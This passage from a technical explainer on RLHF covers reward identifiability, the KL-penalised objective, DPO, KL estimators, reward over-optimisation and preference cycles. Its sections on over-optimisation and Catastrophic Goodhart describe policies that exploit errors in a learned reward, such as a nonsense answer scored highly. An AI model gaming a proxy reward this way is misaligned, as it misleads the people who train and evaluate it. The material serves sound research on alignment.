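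When the whole response is a single action, the episode starts at x and ends after one step, so shaping only adds −Φ(x), and f(x) is the one-step case. Rafailov and colleagues use the wider definition in *From r to Q\** to extend DPO's equivalence to individual tokens. *RED* (2024) uses it to spread a reward over the tokens of a response. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. These rewards sum to the usual reward minus the score of an empty response, which depends only on the prompt.

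Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether this kind of ambiguity matters. Let F(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce with unlimited sampling, and let U(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. F sorts all possible reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and U sorts them into groups that give the same result. The data are sufficient if

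F(R_1) = F(R_2) implies U(R_1) = U(R_2)

for all reward functions R_1 and R_2. In other words, every group formed by the data must fit inside a group formed by the application. Models 1 and 2 from the Dover example are in the same group for F. They are also in the same group if U is the best policy for each prompt, but not if U is the list of responses scoring above 0.5.

They then work out how much each of several kinds of data leaves undetermined about the reward. "Noisy" here means that choices follow the logistic formula with a known precision, and a fragment is any part of a trajectory.

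| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Noiseless ordering of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions and the scale; in some environments, anything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero |
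| Noiseless ordering of complete trajectories | At least the scale, the same shaping and unreachable transitions; the full extent is unknown |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The scale, the same shaping and unreachable transitions |

The result for noisy fragments is much stronger than what RLHF achieves in practice, because it assumes that people can compare fragments of any length, including a single step with an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so the odds of choosing the step over it determine the step's reward. Real labellers don't compare clips with nothing, and comparing clips of equal length leaves a constant per step undetermined. The result for complete trajectories is also stronger than what is achieved in practice for language models, because it assumes that people can compare trajectories from different starting states. Labellers normally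 compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

A lottery is a gamble over outcomes, such as a coin toss between A and C. If someone is indifferent between that lottery and getting B for certain, then B's reward must lie halfway between the rewards of A and C. A noiseless ordering of A, B and C does not determine how their rewards are spaced.

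### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the environment stays the same and the goal is to maximise reward, most of these data are sufficient. Noiseless orderings are the exception, because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the patient child answers with probability 0.8, so lowering the reward for a successful question from 2 to 1.1 makes explaining at once the better choice, even though the order of the outcomes stays the same.

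The usual RLHF objective requires more information about the reward, because with β fixed the optimal policy also depends on the reward's scale. Skalse and colleagues find the same for policies trained with an entropy bonus, which is closely related to the KL penalty. Rescaling the reward changes such a policy, although potential shaping does not. Choices between lotteries are therefore enough to find the policy with the highest reward, but not the best policy for a given β.

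Reusing a reward in a changed environment can be much riskier. Suppose the developer knows only that asking the patient child a question is worth 1.6 on average. This fits rewards of 2 if the child answers and 0 otherwise, but it also fits rewards of 1 if the child answers and 4 otherwise, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. With the impatient child, asking is worth 0.8 under the first pair of rewards and 2.8 under the second, so the two pairs lead to opposite decisions about whether to ask.

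Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the data reveal only the expected value of each action, then for any choice of expected rewards wherever the transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the data and produces those rewards in the new environment. The theorem covers demonstrations, because a demonstrator's policy depends on the expected values of the actions. It also covers comparisons made by regret, which depend only on the optimal advantage. Comparisons of complete conversations avoid this problem if people judge what happened, because they would show directly whether people prefer the conversation in which the child answers. But they give no information about transitions that were impossible during data collection and become possible later. The theorem relies on the reward depending on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

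Whether ambiguity is acceptable also depends on what the reward is for, as Skalse and Abate (2024) argue about learning from demonstrations in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An inferred reward that differs from someone's real preferences is good enough for imitating them if it produces the right behaviour, but not for understanding what they want.

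Combining two sources of data can leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either source alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens when each source rules out some reward functions that the other allows. Within one environment, however, most of the sources they studied left similar ambiguities, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

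## The training objective: high reward, close to a reference policy

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to score well on it without moving too far from the reference policy. The objective is the last line of the chain:

J_β(π) = E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)} [ r_φ(x, y) ] − β E_{x∼ρ} [ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

In the tides example, always writing A earns the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. With β = 1, this policy scores 0.39, which is less than the reference policy's 0.9, since the reference policy has no KL penalty. The best policy lies between the two, and an exact formula gives it. For now, we assume that the fitted reward is correct.

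### Deriving the best policy

The objective is an average over prompts, and a sufficiently flexible policy can respond to each prompt independently, so we can maximize the objective one prompt at a time.

1. Write both terms as one sum: Σ_y π(y|x) ( r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ).
2. Since r = β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm: −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)) ].
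3. The quantities π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

4. Replace π_ref e^(r/β) with Z π* in step 2. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).
5. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy, and its score is β log Z(x).

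With β = 1, the products for A, B and C are 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.478, 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.359 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Their sum, Z, is 3.137, and dividing each product by Z gives the third row of the table.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.494 | 0.180 | 1.146 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 1.375 | 0.232 |
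| 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.248 | 0.020 | 1.712 | 0.722 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.608 |

The last row is rounded. B keeps a probability of about 0.0001, because e^(r/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in general that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. A response that the reference policy can never produce also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

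A real language model may be unable to represent π* exactly. By step 4, training then favours the reachable policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), which may be much less varied than π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose a model can reach only two policies. One gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy. The other repeats a single answer, is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. The second policy's expected reward is 0.04 higher and its penalty is 4β larger, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.01.

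### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and e^(r/β) takes the place of the evidence. In the example, the prior favours B over A by 2.5 to 1. With β = 1, the evidence favours A by 2.72 to 1, so the posterior favours A by 1.09 to 1. Halving β squares the evidence ratio, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

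On this reading, the penalty adds caution and also preserves a full distribution over responses. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They want to avoid it because a full distribution can also represent the model's uncertainty.

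The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for example, can reach π* without training. It draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability e^((r − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest reward. With β = 1, this accepts A every time, B 37% of the time and C 14% of the time, and the accepted responses follow π* exactly. Each accepted response takes 2.4 draws on average, or 3.7 with β = 0.5. For a real model, where the best responses may be extremely rare, the number of draws could be enormous.

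In this reading, though, the developer constructs the evidence rather than observing it, by deciding to exponentiate the reward and choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings. It also did not explain why expected reward in experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### From the formula to a training run

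Developers can't calculate Z(x) directly, because the sum covers every possible response. They instead sample responses from the current policy and run reinforcement learning on a penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The objective is the average of R under π_θ. At the start of training, π_θ equals the reference policy, so R is just the reward. At the optimum, every response has the same penalised reward, β log Z(x). With β = 1, the penalised rewards of A, B and C are 2 − 0.86, 1 + 0.14 and 0 + 1.14, which all equal 1.14, so shifting probability from one response to another gains nothing.

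Like the DPO score discussed earlier, the penalty splits into one term per token:

log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t log [ π_θ(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ]

Each token receives −β times its own log ratio as a reward, and the last token also receives r_φ. In the two-token version of the example, the optimal policy with β = 1 receives −0.13 for "Moon" and 2 − 0.73 = 1.27 for "pulls", which again add up to 1.14.

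Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty besides keeping the reward model reliable. It encourages variety, since −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref. It also forms part of the task, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. In a test with a known reward, policies that moved further from the original model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

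The controller they used to hold the divergence near a target, mentioned earlier, works as follows. After batch t, it computes the relative error, limited to 20% either way, and adjusts β by a tenth of that:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

In one experiment the target KL divergence was 8 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A measured value of 12 would be 50% too high, so the limit would apply and β would rise by 2%. A value of 7.2 would lower β by 1%. Even if the divergence stayed far above the target, β would take 35 batches to double.

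The penalty covers only the prompts used in this stage of training, and the model can still get worse at other things. InstructGPT lost ground on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French–English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raise the likelihood of text from the original pretraining data. If c is the weight on these updates, the objective becomes

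J_β(π_θ) + c E_{z∼pretraining data} [ log π_θ(z) ]

This version is called PPO-ptx, and labellers liked its responses as much as the earlier version's. Both terms act on the same parameters, so the formula for π* no longer describes the result exactly.

### How the penalty's estimator changes the gradient

Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let q = π_ref(y_t|s_t) / π_θ(y_t|s_t). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators:

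- K1 = −log q
- K3 = q − 1 − log q

The extra q − 1 in K3 averages to zero under π_θ, so K1 and K3 both have the right mean. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives each 0.5. K1 is −0.59 for the first response and 1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

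A correct estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing θ changes both the penalty on each response and the probability of sampling that response, and both affect the average penalty. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward, training accounts only for the change in sampling probabilities. If they add it to the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in each response's penalty. For K1, the changes in the penalties average to zero, so the whole gradient comes from the change in sampling probabilities. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is subtracted from the reward, but only noise when it is added to the loss.

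The table below gives the gradients in the example with respect to the log odds of the first response. A negative gradient means the penalty pushes the first response's probability up, towards the reference value of 0.9. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training language models.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient (true value −0.55) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.55 | Stable |
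| K1 in the loss | 0 | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.15 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | −0.40 | Stable |

Using K3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference. For example, if the policy has drifted to probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the true gradient is −0.40, but this method gives +0.40.

GRPO popularised K3 in the loss, which in effect penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), at each token. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% and 4%. These runs used automatic answer checks as rewards, so they are evidence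 about gradients, not about how well the penalty controls errors in a reward model.

A third estimator, K2, is half the square of log q. In the example it gives 0.73, which overestimates the divergence, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that using K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy. The same paper combines K3's value with K2's gradient. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), K3 caused severe gradient spikes while K2 stayed smooth. Two papers that state the same KL-penalised objective may therefore optimise different things.

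### Direct preference optimisation

Each reward function has one optimal policy, and the formula can be rearranged to express the reward function in terms of its optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this to derive DPO in four steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain β log Z(x), so it cancels.
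3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( β log [π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)] − β log [π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] )

4. Replace the unknown π* with the trainable π_θ and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. The loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

In the tides example with β = 1, the log ratios of A and B are 0.86 and −0.14. They differ by 1, which gives σ(1) = 73.1%, the original probability that people choose A.

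The gradient raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It gives the most weight to badly mis-ordered pairs, as in training a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's text could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO.

DPO trains the policy without a reward network or sampling. It still assumes that one latent reward explains everyone's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, and it keeps the KL-penalised objective with its β and π_ref. It also needs comparisons that cover the relevant responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the compared responses as π_ref. If that model isn't available, they approximate it by first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses.

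With unlimited comparisons of every pair, an exact optimiser and a flexible enough policy, both methods arrive at the same π*. With finite data, they can arrive at different policies. Suppose people compare only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy with probabilities 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096 has the same loss as one with 0.052, 0.048 and 0.900, which nearly always writes C, the vague answer. RLHF also has no data on C, but its fitted reward model still assigns C a reward. If that reward is 0, the RLHF objective is higher for the first policy, because RLHF samples C during training and penalises the increase in C's probability from 0.3 under the reference policy to 0.9.

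The two methods also differ when A wins every comparison with B. The DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio π_θ(A)/π_θ(B) grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model's loss also keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B grows, but the developer can regularise the model or stop its training early. If the resulting gap is 3, the penalty in the next stage limits the change in the odds of A over B to a factor of e^(3/β).

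Nika and colleagues compare the methods for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They measure how far each method's expected latent reward falls short of the best possible. If π_opt is the policy with the highest latent reward, the shortfalls grow as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- RLHF: β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n)
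- DPO: β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn)

Lowering β shrinks the first term but raises DPO's second term. When β is √(d_P/n), that term is also √(d_P/n). With 10,000 comparisons, 25 reward features and 400 policy features, the second term is 0.05 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO. RLHF therefore has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy. If the true reward is not linear in the features, however, RLHF has an additional error that more data doesn't remove. DPO also has an additional error, but it shrinks with a suitable choice of β, so neither method is better in general, even in this simple setting.

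### When the fitted reward is wrong

In practice r_φ contains errors, and the optimal policy amplifies them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as exponential tilting of the model's output distribution, which can amplify a misaligned reward. Overestimating one response's reward by 1 in the formula for π* multiplies its odds relative to any other response by 2.7 when β = 1, by 7.4 when β = 0.5 and by 22,000 when β = 0.1.

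Suppose the reward model is too impressed by technical vocabulary and gives B a reward of 2.5 instead of 1. The optimal policies become:

| β | A | B | C | KL | Expected r_φ | Expected r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.674 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 2.11 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.774 | 0.038 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.869 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 1.12 |
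| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.68 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The fitted reward keeps rising, but the latent reward peaks and then falls. The policy first improves by dropping C, then mostly replaces A with B. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the proxies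 and tracked the policies' gold scores.

With d = √KL(π ‖ π_init), where π_init is the initial policy, the gold score followed these laws:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d.

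Larger proxies had a smaller b, which delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Raising β stopped the policy sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They set β to 0 for the rest of their reinforcement-learning runs, and the gold score still rose before it fell. Avoiding the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe may therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the objective. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty could be sensitive to other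 training settings, and PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update.

They offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so choosing high proxy scores partly selects for noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. It still rises, so noise of this kind can't explain a decline. They attribute the decline to responses unlike those in the training data, for which a pattern such as longer answers being better no longer holds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. This fits the formula for π*, in which e^(r/β) is largest for those responses.

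Gao and colleagues' formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons as the policy changes would help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with a new reward model, and a and b stay the same, the total is k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)). This is b d log k more than a single round achieves. They did not test these assumptions.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s, and that the initial policy has no information about these rewards. If κ is the allowed KL divergence, n the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the initial policy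 is at most

s √( 2 min{ κ, log(1 + 2pn) } )

The first limit helps explain the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left open. It matches the tides example closely, even though those rewards aren't normally distributed. With s = 0.7, the limit on the gain is 0.48 at κ = 0.232 and 0.84 at κ = 0.722, and the actual gains with the correct reward are 0.475 and 0.812. The second limit arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the policy can do no better than the best of those relevant to the prompt.

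The developer should therefore let κ grow roughly with log(pn), because a smaller κ wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the second limit by about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, one based on the square root 80.3%, and a straight line 57.1%. The data clearly rule out the square root and the straight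 line but barely separate the two logarithmic curves, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiments reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and used no human labels. The theory assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, whereas real reward models generalise between similar responses.

### What the penalty guarantees

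The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the optimal policy must have at least as high an average fitted reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed the gain in average fitted reward divided by β. The penalty also limits the effect of the reward model's errors if the fitted rewards all lie within a range of width G. The optimal policy then makes no response more than e^(G/β) times as probable as the reference policy does, so the average size of the errors can grow by at most that factor. For G = 2, the factor is 7.4 with β = 1, 55 with β = 0.5 and nearly 500 million with β = 0.1.

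These guarantees don't ensure that the latent reward improves. Suppose the reference policy has one chance in a million of writing a fourth explanation of the tides, a string of nonsense with a latent reward of 0 but a fitted reward of 20. The average error under the reference policy is only 0.00002, so a test on ordinary samples would almost certainly miss it. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the nonsense 99.4% of the time. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model that accurate still leads to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

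*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the fitted reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, a policy that raises the probability of exceeding 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 gains about 20 in expected reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Raising the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. A policy can thus earn an arbitrarily high fitted reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy, and its latent reward may not improve at all.

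If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the latent reward, and the latent reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the latent reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and it fails in the table above, where the whole error belongs to B.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none that a policy could use to gain much reward at a low KL divergence. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but future rewards could have heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked despite imperfect rewards.

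### Other measures of distance

Some weaknesses come from the choice of divergence. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over what the new policy writes, so it penalizes a policy only slightly when it stops writing something. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β sharply reduced this divergence, while the reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), fell much more slowly. It attributes this to the policy having dropped some useful ways of reasoning.

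The penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite if π gives zero probability to a response that π_ref can produce. The χ² divergence, Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x) − 1, penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The same kind of derivation gives the optimal policy for each penalty, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table uses a separate β for each penalty, chosen so that the expected reward in the original tides example is 1.375.

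| Penalty | Optimal policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | π_ref e^(r/β) / Z | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | β π_ref / (λ − r) | 0.504 | 0.367 | 0.129 |
| χ² | π_ref (r − λ) / (2β), or 0 if negative | 0.413 | 0.549 | 0.038 |

These policies are fairly similar, but they give very different probabilities to the one-in-a-million nonsense answer. With the same values of β, its probability is 99.4% under the usual penalty, 95% under the reversed KL penalty and 0.002% under the χ² penalty. Under χ², a response's probability grows in proportion to its reward, not exponentially. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues proved that χ² regularisation offers guarantees that KL regularisation can't.

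However, the χ² penalty would hold back the fourth explanation just as firmly if it really were worth 20. A rare mistake and a rare excellent answer can have the same reference probability and the same fitted reward, and any penalty computed from only those two numbers would then be the same for both.

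## When no single reward function fits the preferences

A fitted reward can be wrong because of noise, poor coverage or too few comparisons. In other cases, no single reward function fits the preferences. Suppose three equally large groups read the explanations of the tides, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century mathematician who studied it in elections.

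No reward function can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If people hold each of these preferences by odds of two to one, Bradley–Terry requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, for each pair. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If people compare the pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair. With equal rewards, the optimal policy is the reference policy for any β. In a real dataset, the fitted rewards would differ slightly by chance, and a small β would turn those differences into a strong preference.

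*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can match every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is a cycle, a larger network doesn't help. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from preferences that no single score can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they let the model distinguish responses that form a cycle.

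### Evidence of cycles

Evidence about cycles comes from human choices, rankings of models and language models' own choices, but only the first bears directly on whether a reward model can represent people's preferences. Direct counts of cycles in people's choices between chatbot responses are scarce. The closest human evidence is *TASTE* (2026), in which designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1% of the time. The observed rates were at or below this for all nine criteria, and significantly below it for four. *TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common ordering, with individual noise, and did not form opposing factions. The data fit that conclusion but don't rule out factions, because two factions of unequal size with fixed rankings never produce a cycle, since the larger one wins every comparison.

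Elections provide a rough analogy. *BallotRank* (2026) looks for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. There was one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. Elections with a Condorcet winner may still have had cycles among the other candidates. The cyclic test set in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests whether a model can learn cycles. The paper constructs them by switching criteria between pairs, for example judging one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness, so the set doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

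More data exist on rankings of whole models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise could produce them (p = 0.008). In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found a cycle in Chatbot Arena's image-related tasks, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe such violations of transitivity as common, yet every dataset they tested had a Condorcet winner.

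Preferences between models can form a cycle even when preferences between responses don't. Suppose everyone ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C at mathematics, C, A, B at fiction and B, C, A at programming. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in most votes, although one reward function explains every vote. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* acknowledges that pooling prompts and voters can create such cycles.

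Language models' own choices show larger inconsistencies, which matters when AI labels replace human ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. For nearly every combination of model and task, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any single ordering with independent noise to explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering, which suggests that one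 model can behave like the three groups of readers. But for some models and tasks the mixture needed only one ordering, so multiple orderings can't explain all the inconsistencies.

Simple counts of circular answers are harder to interpret. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's judgements of long answers were circular 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. As calculated earlier, independent noise alone would make about 13% of triplets circular in the tides example, even though a good reward function exists there.

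### Weak majorities and strong minorities

People can also disagree without forming a cycle, and then a reward function may fit their choices perfectly and still mislead. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility, a measure of how much each person values a response, and 40% prefer B by 5. Everyone chooses without error, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), which favours A by 0.41. Average utility favours B:

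0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.94

If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a policy trained with β = 1 produces A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. A policy trained with β = 0.1 produces A 98% of the time, although 40% of people strongly object.

This problem can't be detected from the choices alone, because the data would be identical if the 60% preferred A by 5 and the 40% preferred B by 0.1, and A would then be better on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons pooled in this way, even with unlimited data.

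Noise helps here for the reason given earlier. If each person instead follows Bradley–Terry with a precision of 1, the 60% who prefer A are nearly indifferent and choose it 52% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B almost always choose B. A then wins 32% of comparisons, and the fit correctly gives B the higher reward, by 0.76.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of the users giving feedback come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. Training on this feedback then removes information that a minority badly needs. Average utility is a controversial alternative because it requires comparing the strength of different people's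 preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also identify a favourable case, in which the fitted reward function ranks responses by their average utility. This happens if hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably shaped distribution to every response's utility. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

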